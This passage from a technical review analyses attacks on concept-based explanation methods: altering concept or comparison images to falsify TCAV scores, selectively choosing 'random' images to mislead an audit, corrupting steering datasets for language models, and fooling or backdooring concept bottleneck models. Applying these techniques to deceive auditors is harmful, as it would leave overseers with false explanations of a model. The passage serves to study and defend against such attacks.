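At mixed3b, the score for unaltered pictures is 0.90 ± 0.01, but for most of the centroid attacks the margin is around 0.10. The score then depends much more on which random photographs serve as comparison examples. This is what one would expect if little of the original difference remains and the score is instead influenced by chance features of the comparison set.

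The meaning of a score of 0.3 depends on which formula Brown and Kvinge used. They define the magnitude score as the average of the sensitivities. By that definition, stripes still raise the zebra logit after the attack, but by less. Part of the drop could come from a shorter CAV, because they used Captum, which does not scale the CAV to length 1. But every score in the table lies between 0 and 1, as it would under the ratio that Captum's documentation gives as the magnitude score. If they computed that ratio, a score below 0.5 means that the negative sensitivities outweigh the positive ones, so the attack would have turned stripes from evidence for a zebra into evidence against one.

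### The effect of plain noise

The row for Gaussian noise is a control. At three of the four layers, noise barely changed the score or lowered it slightly, so the attack clearly has an effect at those layers that noise does not.

The attack's advantage over noise is smaller at mixed3b, where noise alone produces more than half the fall caused by the attack prepared at that layer. Brown and Kvinge conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even when nobody attacks them, and expect problems whenever the concept examples differ in ordinary ways from the network's training images. The conclusion seems fair, but the paper gives no figure for the strength of the noise, so it is hard to say how much everyday variation would have the same effect.

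### Snakes and birds

The same procedure lowered the score of the concept "scaly" for green snakes, hognose snakes, water snakes and king snakes. An analyst who didn't know of the attack would conclude that the network relies little on scales to identify snakes. One altered set of scaly pictures works for all four classes, as expected from the objective.

Brown and Kvinge say the attack's effect depends on the class, the concept and the layer. For green snakes, it lowered the score only marginally at mixed3b but by a large amount at mixed4a. An attacker therefore can't count on producing a particular score, and an analyst who tests several layers may well find one where the concept still looks important.

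They also attacked a ResNet-18 trained on Caltech-UCSD Birds 200, a set of bird photographs labelled with each bird's features. The concepts were three bill shapes (all-purpose, needle and spatulate) and red as the main colour, and the classes were 70 of the species. For Brewer's blackbird, the attack significantly changed the scores of the three concepts for which the paper plots results. The attack on stripes and zebras might have succeeded because of the mismatch between textures and photographs of objects. The birds dataset avoids this mismatch because its concept labels apply to the same photographs that the network is trained to classify.

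### Corgis, dumbbells and bubbles as honeycomb

For the targeted attack, the researchers looked for concepts with no sensible link to the ImageNet class "honeycomb". They took pictures of Pembroke Welsh corgis and dumbbells from ImageNet, and of bubbly textures from the textures dataset, and pushed all three sets towards the centroid of the texture "honeycombed". They then measured each concept's importance for the "honeycomb" class.

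The scores of all three rose above their original values at the six layers from mixed3a to mixed4d. A reader of these results would believe that the network uses corgis to recognise honeycombs.

Still, the evidence for the targeted attack is thinner than for the untargeted one. It covers three concepts, one target and one class, while the untargeted attack was tested on six concept–class pairs on ImageNet and many more on birds. A targeted attack is also formally meant to make the result for "corgi" match the result for "honeycombed" without an attack, which is stricter than raising the score. The chart has no line for "honeycombed", so it shows that the corgi scores rose but not how close they came to the target. The targeted attack also has no noise control, although noise is a less likely explanation here because it would have to raise the scores of three unrelated concepts at every layer.

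### Relative scores

An attack can also falsify a relative score, which compares two concepts. For zebras, Brown and Kvinge compared "striped" with "dotted" and "zigzagged" at the layers mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e. Before the attack, stripes correctly scored as more important than dots or zigzags. After an untargeted attack on the striped pictures, dots scored far higher than stripes at all three layers. Zigzags scored clearly higher than stripes at mixed4c and slightly higher at the other two.

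The likely explanation is that the altered striped pictures now behave like random photographs. The test then compares dots with random photographs, and the network may well treat a dotted texture as more zebra-like than a picture of a bus.

If so, the result depends on how the network treats the second concept. In the worked example, stripes would still rank ahead of dots, because dots strongly lower the zebra logit and the attack doesn't alter them. The attacked stripes at $(1.5,1.5)$ and the unaltered dots at $(1,4)$ give a relative CAV of $(1,-5)/\sqrt{26}$, and all five derivatives are positive. The relative sign-count score rises from 0.8 to 1, and the magnitude score falls only from 1.56 to 1.22. An attacker who expects a relative comparison would have to take the second concept into account, which the untargeted attack doesn't do.

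### Networks the attacker has not seen

Brown and Kvinge tested whether an attack prepared on a substitute network still works on other networks. They altered striped pictures using InceptionV1, then ran TCAV with them on two quite different networks. One was MobileNetV2, a small network built for phones. The other was a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They tested the three MobileNetV2 layers that were initially sensitive to stripes, and every second block of the Vision Transformer from 2 to 10.

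The score of "striped" for zebras fell significantly everywhere except at block 4 of the Vision Transformer. This is a strong result for an attack on networks with such different architectures, and it makes the rival without access to the victim's network a more realistic threat.

The test has two limitations. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, and networks with the same training data may share weaknesses that a hospital's own network would not have. The test also covers only the untargeted attack on a single concept, without a noise control for the two new networks. An untargeted attack only has to disrupt the concept, for example by making stripes meaningless to an unfamiliar network. Making corgis look like honeycombs to that network is presumably much harder, because the altered pictures would have to land near the right place in a space the attacker has never seen.

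### Faceted feature visualization

To support the claim that the attacker need not know the method, the researchers tried the same kind of altered pictures on a method with a very different output. Feature visualization generates an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly, by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as boats and the legs of cats, and the resulting image is then a muddle. Faceted feature visualization, which Goh and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a CAV to pull the image towards one concept at a time. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, it looks for the image $x$ that maximises

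$$f_{l,i}(x) + v \cdot \big( f_l(x) \odot \nabla f_{l,i}(x) \big) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards a strong response from the neuron. The second rewards images in which the activations that drive the neuron line up with the concept's direction $v$.

Altered concept examples corrupt $v$ in the same way as in TCAV, because $v$ comes from the same kind of linear classifier. For one channel of mixed4d, the images made before the attack show recognisable stripes or dots, depending on the concept, while those made after it have no visible connection with either.

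For a numerical test, Brown and Kvinge generated five images for every channel in four layers: one with no concept, two with separate sets of clean striped and comparison pictures, one with noisy striped pictures and one with attacked striped pictures. They compared the five resulting collections using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of the activations that two collections of images produce in another network. Identical collections have distance 0.

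| | No concept | Clean, run 1 | Clean, run 2 | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, run 1 | 1.08 | | | |
| Clean, run 2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | | |
| Noisy | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.14 | |
| Attacked | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.36 |

The results of the two clean runs differ by 0.26, while the results from the attacked images differ from them by 1.39 and 1.34. The attack changes the result about five times as much as choosing a new set of clean images does.

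But by this measure, random noise does nearly as well as 20 rounds of optimisation. The noisy images are 1.21 and 1.14 away from the clean runs, and only 0.36 away from the attacked ones. The experiment is good evidence that faceted feature visualization is fragile, and that an attacker who knows nothing about the method can ruin it by altering the concept images. It gives only weak evidence that this takes a token-pushing attack. The attack was also untargeted, so it destroyed the link with stripes without creating a link to another concept.

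### Whether the altered score is still correct

One can argue that TCAV's result was correct. The network represents the altered corgis much as it represents honeycomb patterns, because the attacker optimised them for this. Moving activations in the direction from random photographs to the altered corgis raises the logit for "honeycomb". TCAV accurately measures how the class output responds to whatever the supplied pictures have in common inside the network.

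Work on ordinary adversarial examples supports the factual part of this argument. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* follows an attack that gradually makes an image model mistake a lemon for a tomato. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations detect concepts such as shape and colour. As the attack proceeds, the classifier for "ovaloid" stops detecting the lemon's shape. The attack therefore changes the concepts that can be read from the activations as well as the final label.

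The attack makes the score's label misleading. A high score for "corgi" leads the reader to believe, wrongly, that a corgi in a photograph would push the network towards "honeycomb". Photographs of real corgis still give the low score they gave before the attack. With stripes, the error is in the opposite direction. The network responds as it always did to the ordinary stripes on the zebras in the explained images, and the low score describes only the attacker's altered pictures. In both cases the score is calculated correctly but given the wrong name, because the concept examples do not stand for the concept inside the network, as the first premise requires.

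The argument explains why the attack is hard to notice. A second analyst who repeats the calculation with the same pictures will get the same score, and a significance test over 500 comparison sets may well confirm it. But the argument fits the untargeted attack less well than the targeted one. Images that Brown and Kvinge generated from the attacked CAVs still looked largely like the original concept, so the network does not represent the altered stripes simply as "a random photograph".

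### Language and medical models

Brown and Kvinge tested two methods, both only on image classifiers. They note that TCAV works with any kind of input and that the attack still needs to be studied on language. They also leave open how it would affect visualisation methods that average over many images or activations. Their attack appears to have been repeated only once, in 2025, again on GoogLeNet. No one seems to have published a repetition on a language model or a medical model.

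*Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* is the nearest medical work, though it involves no tampering. It applies TCAV to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in heart recordings. A concept's apparent influence could change direction when the researchers retrained the same network from a different random start. That instability would make an attack harder to recognise, because random variation in training could also explain an unexpected score.

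The closest study on language models is *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). It concerns steering, which uses a direction in a model's activations to change its output. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of answers with a trait and answers without it, which makes it the simplest kind of CAV. The researchers corrupted some of the example answers for six traits, such as seeking power or wealth, and measured how well the resulting directions still steered three open models.

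Replacing even 40% of the examples with random strings did little harm, but swapping the labels "with" and "without" did serious damage once more than about 20% were swapped. Replacing some examples with examples of a different trait was the strongest corruption, because it weakened the intended behaviour and introduced the other one. This is close to a targeted attack on a concept, and the geometry matches the worked example. Random strings and swapped labels mostly shortened the direction vector, while examples of another trait turned it, and only turning would affect a CAV scaled to length 1.

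Anderson and colleagues found that steering mostly withstood corruption of up to 10 to 20% of the examples. This result is not reassuring about token pushing, because their attacker replaces some of the examples with text that a careful reader could spot, whereas Brown and Kvinge alter every picture slightly. Neither group tested subtle changes to only part of a concept set. In the worked example, moving half of the dotted pictures to $(4,2)$ raises the sign-count score from 0 to 0.4 and the magnitude score from −1 to −0.08. This would hide the fact that dots count against a zebra, but it would not make them look important.

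## Altering the comparison images

A CAV comes from a set of concept images and a set of comparison images, and the comparison set influences its direction as much as the concept set does. The concept examples are therefore not the "single point of failure" that Brown and Kvinge call them in their threat model. An attacker who can't alter the striped photographs can still change the score of "striped" by choosing the comparison images.

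### A difference between two averages

This is clearest for the simplest CAV, the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls it PatternCAV and derives it by using ordinary linear regression to predict each entry of the activation from the label, "concept" or "comparison". The usual classifier instead predicts the label from the activation. The slope for each entry is its covariance with the label divided by the variance of the label, and the slopes together form the CAV.

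Let the label $t$ be 1 for concept examples and 0 for comparison examples, and let $\alpha$ be the share of concept examples. The variance of the label is then $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If $m_C$ and $m_N$ are the mean activations of the concept and comparison examples, the covariance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)(m_C - m_N)$, so

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = m_C - m_N .$$

Moving the comparison mean therefore has the same effect on $v$ as moving the concept mean equally far in the opposite direction.

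In the worked example, the striped pictures have mean activation $(4,1)$ and the random ones $(1,1)$. Suppose the attacker keeps the striped pictures but supplies a comparison set with mean $(4,-2)$. The difference is now $(0,3)$, and the CAV changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The derivatives for the five zebra photographs become −1, −1, −2, 0 and −1. The sign-count score of "striped" falls from 0.8 to 0, and the magnitude score from 1.2 to −1. These are the original scores of "dotted", because the two concepts now have the same CAV.

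The attack works because the new comparison images are, on average, as stripy as the striped ones. The stripes therefore cancel in the subtraction, and the CAV reflects whatever else differs between the two sets.

The accuracy of the linear classifier does not reveal the attack. The two means are 3 apart both before and after it. If each set spreads evenly around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the best flat boundary classifies about 93% of the pictures correctly in both cases.

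The attacker may not have to replace the whole comparison set. The table shows the effect of replacing only some of the random pictures with pictures that have mean $(4,-2)$.

| Share replaced | Comparison mean | Sign-count score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 40% | (2.2, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 60% | (2.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.17 |
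| 80% | (3.4, −1.4) | 0.2 | −0.68 |
| 100% | (4, −2) | 0 | −1 |

Replacing a fifth of the comparison images lowers the magnitude score by almost a quarter but leaves the sign-count score unchanged, because no derivative has changed sign yet.

### PatternCAV, FastCAV and ridge regression

Computing the CAV in some other way may not avoid the attack. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show in *Concept activation vectors* that several of the alternatives are nearly the same.

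They treat the CAV as a random vector, because each set of pictures is only a sample. Suppose the activations of concept examples have mean $\mu_C$ and covariance $\Sigma_C$, a matrix that describes how widely they spread in each direction. Let $\mu_N$ and $\Sigma_N$ be the same quantities for the comparison examples. With $n_C$ and $n_N$ pictures in the two sets, PatternCAV has

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N} .$$

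The covariance of $v$ measures the variation that comes from randomly sampling the comparison images. This variation slightly changes the vector's direction even between unmanipulated comparison sets, and it shrinks as the sets grow. The expected vector doesn't depend on the number of images. An attacker who shifts $\mu_N$ changes the expected vector, so neither larger samples nor averaging over repeated runs can remove the effect.

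Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, wanted a faster method for large networks. Their vector points from the mean of all the activations, concept and comparison together, to the concept mean. Since the overall mean lies on the line between the two separate means,

$$v_{\text{fast}} = m_C - \frac{n_C\, m_C + n_N\, m_N}{n_C + n_N} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}\,(m_C - m_N) .$$

The factor is one half when the two sets are the same size, the case Schnoor and colleagues prove. It is 5/9 with 40 concept examples and 50 comparison examples. Because the factor is always positive, FastCAV and PatternCAV point in the same direction. They are identical when scaled to length 1, and their TCAV scores are the same.

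Ridge regression is a true classifier. It predicts the labels +1 and −1 from the activations, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on long weight vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the $n$ activations and $y$ lists their labels, the solution is

$$w = \Big(\tfrac{1}{n} X X^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \frac{X y}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

When $\lambda$ is large enough, the matrix in brackets is almost $\lambda I$, so multiplying by its inverse is almost the same as dividing by $\lambda$. This leaves the direction of $Xy$, the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the comparison activations. For sets of equal size, this is again the direction $m_C - m_N$. On synthetic data, Schnoor and colleagues confirmed that ridge regression's accuracy comes close to that of the other two methods as the penalty grows.

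The value $\lambda = \sqrt{n}$, used to illustrate this step, may be too small in practice. The penalty has to outweigh the average squared size of the activations along every direction, and that size can far exceed $\sqrt{n}$ in a layer that produces hundreds of thousands of numbers. The result is safer to read as a limit, with ridge regression approaching a difference of means as the penalty grows.

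This proof does not cover the support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for TCAV, but Schmalwasser and colleagues give a looser argument for it. If both sets follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions, FastCAV gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups. An SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's method applied only to its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary. In layers with very many dimensions, most examples are support vectors. Near the end of the image network ResNet50, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors.

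The measurements fit the argument fairly well. Across seven networks, the average cosine similarity between the FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. However, in one layer of a Vision Transformer, the SVM vector separated the two sets with 95% accuracy and the FastCAV vector with only 55%. The two accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors.

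An attacker can therefore use one comparison set against several fitting methods. The set with mean $(4,-2)$ turns PatternCAV and FastCAV to exactly $(0,1)$. Even a classifier whose vector was 36 degrees from $(0,1)$ would give "striped" a score of at most 0.4, half the honest value. Changing the fitting method may therefore not help the analyst, although Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the similarity on honest images and it could be lower on an attacked set.

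### When the spread of the comparison images matters

Where the methods differ, a trained classifier can give the attacker another way to change the concept direction, because its direction depends on the spread of the activations as well as their means. In Fisher's method, for example, the direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(m_C - m_N)$, where $\Sigma$ is the pooled covariance within the two sets.

Suppose the attacker keeps the comparison mean at its original value of $(1,1)$ but picks pictures in which one number tends to be high when the other is low. If the two numbers have equal variance and a correlation of −0.8 within the sets, Fisher's direction is proportional to $(1, 0.8)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The sign-count score of "striped" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the magnitude score falls from 1.2 to 0.31. PatternCAV does not change, because both means stay the same.

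Pahde and colleagues showed the same weakness without an attacker. They built a two-dimensional classifier with gradient $(1,-1)$ and a concept with direction $(1,1)$, so the concept had no effect on the output. They then added noise along a line and rotated the line. PatternCAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, but the sensitivity from the SVM-based vector changed with the angle. They warn that SVM-based vectors "may produce arbitrary TCAV scores".

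PatternCAV removes this vulnerability but not the main one. The proof that noise doesn't affect it assumes that the noise is independent of the label, so that an irrelevant feature is equally common among concept and comparison examples. An attacker who chooses the comparison set can violate this assumption by making the feature more or less common there than among the concept examples.

A wrong CAV can also undermine attempts to repair a network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a family of methods called ClArC, which repair a network by suppressing the CAV of an unwanted cue or by penalising the network for responding to it. Pahde and colleagues tried one of these methods on a skin-cancer network trained on images to which they had added timestamps as a false clue. Before the repair, the timestamp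 region accounted for 62% of what the network relied on, by a standard attribution measure. Repair with an SVM vector reduced this to 55%, and repair with PatternCAV reduced it to 26%. Both vectors were computed from untampered data. A tampered comparison set could make the repair target the wrong feature, and the owner might believe that the problem was gone.

### An attack on the direction itself

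Schnoor and colleagues present their attack as a worst case. For each class $k$, the attacker picks a sign $s_k$ to avoid: +1 to drive the class's TCAV score towards 0, or −1 to drive it towards 1. The attacker then looks for a vector $w$ that gives as few images as possible the unwanted sign. If $X_k$ holds the images of class $k$ and $a(x)$ is the activation of image $x$, the quantity to minimise is

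$$\sum_{k} \big|\{x \in X_k : s_k\, a(x) \cdot w > 0\}\big| .$$

A count changes in jumps, so its derivative can't be used to decide which way to move $w$. Schnoor and colleagues replace each term in the count with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. An attacker can then lower the sum step by step, as in ordinary training.

Because the sum runs over several classes, a single false vector can distort a concept's apparent importance for all of them at once. For example, it could make stripes look irrelevant to zebras and important to fire engines. Schnoor and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They take three classes and one convolutional layer, run the attack with two choices of the three signs, and plot histograms of the sensitivities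 for each choice.

The paper motivates the attack with the analyst's freedom to choose the comparison data, but it doesn't name the variable over which it minimises, so it is unclear what an attacker would alter. The illustration's caption describes a manipulated CAV, and the conclusion describes an attack "directly at the latent space", meaning on activations rather than images. On that reading, the attacker chooses $w$ freely, without using any comparison images.

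The formula also multiplies $w$ by activations, whereas the sensitivity in TCAV multiplies it by gradients, and the two products can have opposite signs for every photograph. Suppose every zebra photograph in the worked example has activation $(4,1)$, and the attacker wants to push the zebra score towards 0. The direction $(1,-5)/\sqrt{26}$ has a negative product with each activation, so it satisfies the formula. But its derivatives for the five photographs are 7, 6, 11, 3 and 4, each divided by $\sqrt{26}$, which are all positive, so the score rises to 1. Since the histograms show sensitivities, the experiment presumably used gradients instead of activations.

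With gradients and a free choice of $w$, the attack can hardly fail. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for explained image $i$. If the layer produces more numbers per image than there are explained images, and no gradient is a combination of the others, then the equations

$$g_i \cdot w = r_i$$

have a solution for any values $r_i$ the attacker likes. Some direction in the layer therefore produces any score for any class, in any network with a large enough layer. The illustration shows how to find such a direction, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could produce one with a plausible set of images.

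### From a direction back to pictures

To turn a false direction into a working attack, the attacker needs comparison images that lead to it. For a difference of means, the requirement is simple. If the concept examples stay as they are, the comparison mean must be

$$m_N = m_C - c\,w \qquad \text{for some } c > 0 .$$

In the example, $w = (0,1)$ and $m_C = (4,1)$, so any mean of the form $(4, 1-c)$ works, and $c = 3$ gives the set used above. The attacker can pick whichever value of $c$ is easiest to reach.

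The choice of $c$ matters because pictures can't produce every activation. Many layers turn negative numbers into zero, so a mean of $(4,-2)$ is impossible there. A mean of $(4,0)$ is still possible and would give the same CAV, so the score of "striped" would still be 0. But the two sets would be only 1 apart instead of 3, and with the same spread as before, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 93% to 69%, which an attentive analyst might question. Schnoor and colleagues avoid the restriction by attacking the direct output of a convolution, where negative numbers are normal.

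The attacker could reach the required mean by altering the comparison images' pixels. The token-pushing attack needs only a picture and a target point in activation space, so with $m_C - c\,w$ as the target, it should work on random photographs as well as on striped ones. No one seems to have tried this.

Altering the comparison images takes more work, though. Brown and Kvinge had to alter only 40 striped pictures at a time, but their TCAV runs drew on 3,500 comparison photographs. An attacker would have to control the whole pool the analyst draws from, so that every run shifts the same way and the false score passes the significance test. Otherwise, the analyst can defeat the attack by downloading different random photographs, which is much easier than collecting new examples of a medical concept. In most settings, I expect the comparison images to be less exposed than the concept images.

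*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) applies adversarial changes to both the concept and the random inputs before recording their activations. It presents this as a way to make CAVs more robust and, despite its name, is not an attack.

### Choosing photographs instead of altering them

A company that supplies the pictures for its own audit could choose them selectively without editing any of them. Suppose it has a large pool of ordinary photographs whose activations are normally distributed around $(1,1)$, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction. It ranks the photographs by the first activation coordinate minus the second and offers only the highest-ranked ones as "random" images.

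If it keeps the top half, the comparison mean moves to about $(1.85, 0.15)$. The sign-count score of "striped" stays at 0.8, and the magnitude score falls from 1.2 to 0.75. If it keeps only the top tenth, the mean moves to about $(2.86, -0.86)$. The sign-count score then falls to 0.4 and the magnitude score to −0.23, so stripes seem to count against a zebra even though every photograph is genuine.

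In a real network, this works only if ordinary photographs vary enough along the direction the attacker needs. Natural images may hardly vary along a direction found by solving equations for the gradients, and then no selection of photographs will produce that direction. An attacker would do better to skip the equations, swap photographs in and out of the comparison set, and keep each swap that moves the score as intended. This requires access to the network, which a company under audit has.

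The selected pictures might still reveal what the company did. In the example, they have more stripes than average, and an auditor would probably notice that a supposedly random set was full of fences and striped shirts. Pictures that share a less obvious feature with the concept examples, such as a plain background or a close-up view, would be harder to object to.

The company also has some freedom in choosing a comparison set, because researchers define it differently. Wenkmann and Garreau draw the images uniformly from the training set. Nicolson and colleagues use random images from the same distribution as the network's data, and Kim and colleagues also allow examples of an opposing concept. Schnoor and colleagues accept pure noise, and one of their tests on ResNet-18 separates the concept "blue" from noise. Each definition gives a different $\mu_N$, and so a different expected CAV.

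In medicine, it isn't clear whether random images or images without the concept make the better comparison. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, using random X-rays as the comparison images. They then switched to X-rays whose written reports ruled the finding out. They expected a cleaner separation, but accuracy fell with all three fitting methods they tried, and they suspect a problem in how they sampled the comparison images. The same switch had raised accuracy for the skin-lesion concepts of Nicolson and colleagues.

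A company could therefore compute the score under several of these definitions, report the most favourable result, and cite a published paper to support its choice. This looks like the most practical way to attack through the comparison images, since it needs neither altered pixels nor an odd-looking set. It is also the least studied, and nobody seems to have published a search for the ordinary-looking comparison set that changes a score the most.

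## Altering the explained images or the model

An auditor who supplies their own concept and comparison images can still get a false score, because the score also depends on the explained images and the network. Altering an explained image changes the point where TCAV takes the gradient, and altering the network changes the gradient.

### Images altered to pass as zebras

Kim and colleagues altered noise and ordinary photographs so that the network would label them "zebra". The attack worked almost perfectly, with reported figures of 100% for the noise and 99% for the photographs, but the TCAV scores of the altered images were distributed differently from those of real zebras.

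Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual distribution of scores for each class and raising an alert when the scores for a batch of images depart from it. They concede that this may not be a sufficient defence.

The attacker in this test tried only to get the label "zebra", not to produce a normal score for stripes. An attacker who knew about the alert could attempt both. The experiment shows that causing a false label does not automatically produce the usual explanation, but it does not show that TCAV scores are hard to falsify by altering the explained images.

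Altering the explained images is a laborious way to change a sign-count score, because each image counts only once. With 50 zebra photographs, as in the Captum tutorial, reversing the sign for one photograph changes the score by 0.02. An attacker would have to alter 20 photographs to lower the score from 0.8 to 0.4, which would falsify the score for only one class. The magnitude score does not limit each image's effect in this way.

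Choosing which photographs to explain is easier. If stripes have a negative derivative for 200 of a company's 1,000 zebra photographs, the score for the full set is 0.8, but the company can give an auditor only 50 of those 200, all real and unaltered, and get a score of 0. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the photographs at random.

The score also depends on how the explained images are chosen. Brown and Kvinge choose them by the network's own classifications, so an altered photograph of a bus that the network classifies as a zebra counts toward the score for zebras.

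### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, explicitly predicts which concepts are present in each image. A concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of concept values, such as how curved a bird's beak is or how narrow the gap in a knee joint is. A class predictor $f$ then computes the class from that list alone, so the whole network is $f(g(x))$. Almost any image network can take this form if one of its layers has exactly one number per concept, but training it requires images with both concept and class labels.

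In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first and stays fixed while the class predictor learns. In joint training, both learn at once, so the concept values also adapt to whatever helps predict the class.

TCAV computes its score from a network that is already trained, and nothing in the network depends on that score. In a concept bottleneck model, however, the predicted class depends on the concept values. A doctor who sees that the model has overrated a bone spur can correct that value, and the model will recompute the disease grade. An attacker who changes a concept value also changes the input to the class predictor, and may unintentionally change the class.

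A falsified TCAV score misdescribes the network, whereas a falsified concept value misdescribes the image, even though it correctly describes what the class predictor received. Since the model needs no concept examples once it is trained, the attacker's most direct target is the image being explained.

Even without an attack, concept values may not measure the concepts they are named after. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes work in which researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still gave values for it. The models must have inferred the concept from something else in the image, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

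### Changing the concepts but not the class

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, looked for image changes that falsify the concept values but keep the class. If $G$ measures how much two lists of concept values differ, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} G\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \arg\max f(g(x+\delta)) = \arg\max f(g(x)) .$$

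The condition on the right keeps the predicted class the same. The researchers count a concept as present when its value reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. An erasure attack pushes present concepts below the threshold, an introduction attack pushes absent ones above it, and a confounding attack does both.

Such changes are possible because many different lists of concepts lead to the same class. Suppose a model with two concepts predicts "gull" whenever their values add up to more than 0.8. An image with values 0.9 and 0.6 shows both concepts. Lowering the second value to 0.1 erases that concept, but the sum is still 1.0, so the model still predicts "gull".

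Sinha and colleagues tested three datasets. The first has handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten of which name the digit. The second has the bird photographs that Brown and Kvinge also used, here with 112 concepts. The third has knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts and a grade for arthritis severity. They attacked 500 test images from each, leaving out images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. The table gives the share of concepts that the erasure attack flipped. The knee concepts are measurements rather than yes-or-no features, so a flip there means the value changed by more than 2.

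| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary adversarial attack | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Sinha and colleagues propose the hybrid models as a compromise. They train only the concept predictor in the first half of training, then the whole network at a slower rate in the second half. The ordinary attack in the first row does not target the concept values and flips hardly any of them, so the concepts change because an attack targets them rather than because of any small disturbance.

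The knee results matter most. In one example, the attack made the value for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone very high without changing the disease grade. Sinha and colleagues warn that a doctor might prescribe expensive medication or even surgery for a problem that does not exist.

For digits and birds, the percentages may overstate the effect on the model. Moving a value from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete erasure, although the class predictor receives nearly the same number. A digit model can presumably lose the concept "this is a 7" this way and keep predicting 7, because the value for 7 remains the highest of the ten. A person reading a list of present and absent concepts would still be misled. The knee results don't have this problem, because a change of 2 is large.

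The introduction attack added false concepts equal to about 30 to 33% of the number originally present on birds, and 71 to 114% on digits. The digit percentages exaggerate the effect, since a digit image has at most three original concepts and one or two false ones can be enough to reach 100%. In both datasets, the attacked images kept at least 92% of their original concepts, so a reader would see most of the correct concepts along with some false ones.

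The confounding attack changed the overall list of concepts the most. Sinha and colleagues compared the lists from before and after the attack using Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On birds, the similarity fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, so at most a quarter of all the concepts listed appeared both times. On digits, it fell to around 0.4.

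They conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, and suggest this is because such concepts are more likely to depend on accidental correlations with the class. The erasure results fit this explanation, but the confounding attack on knees does not, since it moved the average concept by 1.06 in the sequential model and by only 0.57 in the joint one. I would not choose sequential training for security based on this evidence.

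### Training on altered images

The defence in the table's last two rows is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. For each training image, Sinha and colleagues use projected gradient descent to produce a version that looks the same but whose predicted concepts are as wrong as possible. They then train the network to reduce its class error, its concept error on the original image, and its concept error on the altered one.

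In the knee results, the confounding attack moves the average concept by less than 0.006 with the defence, about a hundredth of the smallest change without the defence. I am somewhat suspicious of such a large improvement, because adversarial training can flatten the gradients that the attacker follows without removing the weakness. An attack that does not rely on gradients might then still succeed.

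The defence is much weaker on birds. After a confounding attack, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.5, so roughly half of the concepts on the two lists appear on only one of them. False concepts added by the introduction attack fall from 33% to 13% for joint training, but only from 31% to 23% for hybrid training, which Sinha and colleagues present as the better method.

Other attacks begin before the model is in use. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang describe a backdoor attack by Lai and colleagues in which a particular combination of concept values triggers the model to output a class the attacker chose. Lai and colleagues later proposed a defence that compares the votes of several simpler classifiers. Sinha and Zhang also rate ten concept model designs and consider only two robust to altered inputs. Both designs use separate representations for each concept's presence and absence.

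### Attacks inside the concept layer

An attacker can also use the concepts to change the class. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, works out the smallest change to the concept values that makes a model choose another class. If the class predictor is linear, each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and the answer is a short formula. Let $\beta$ be the lead of the current class $y$ over the target class $t$. To bring the two level, the attacker needs

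$$\delta = \frac{\beta}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{\beta}{\|w_t - w_y\|} .$$

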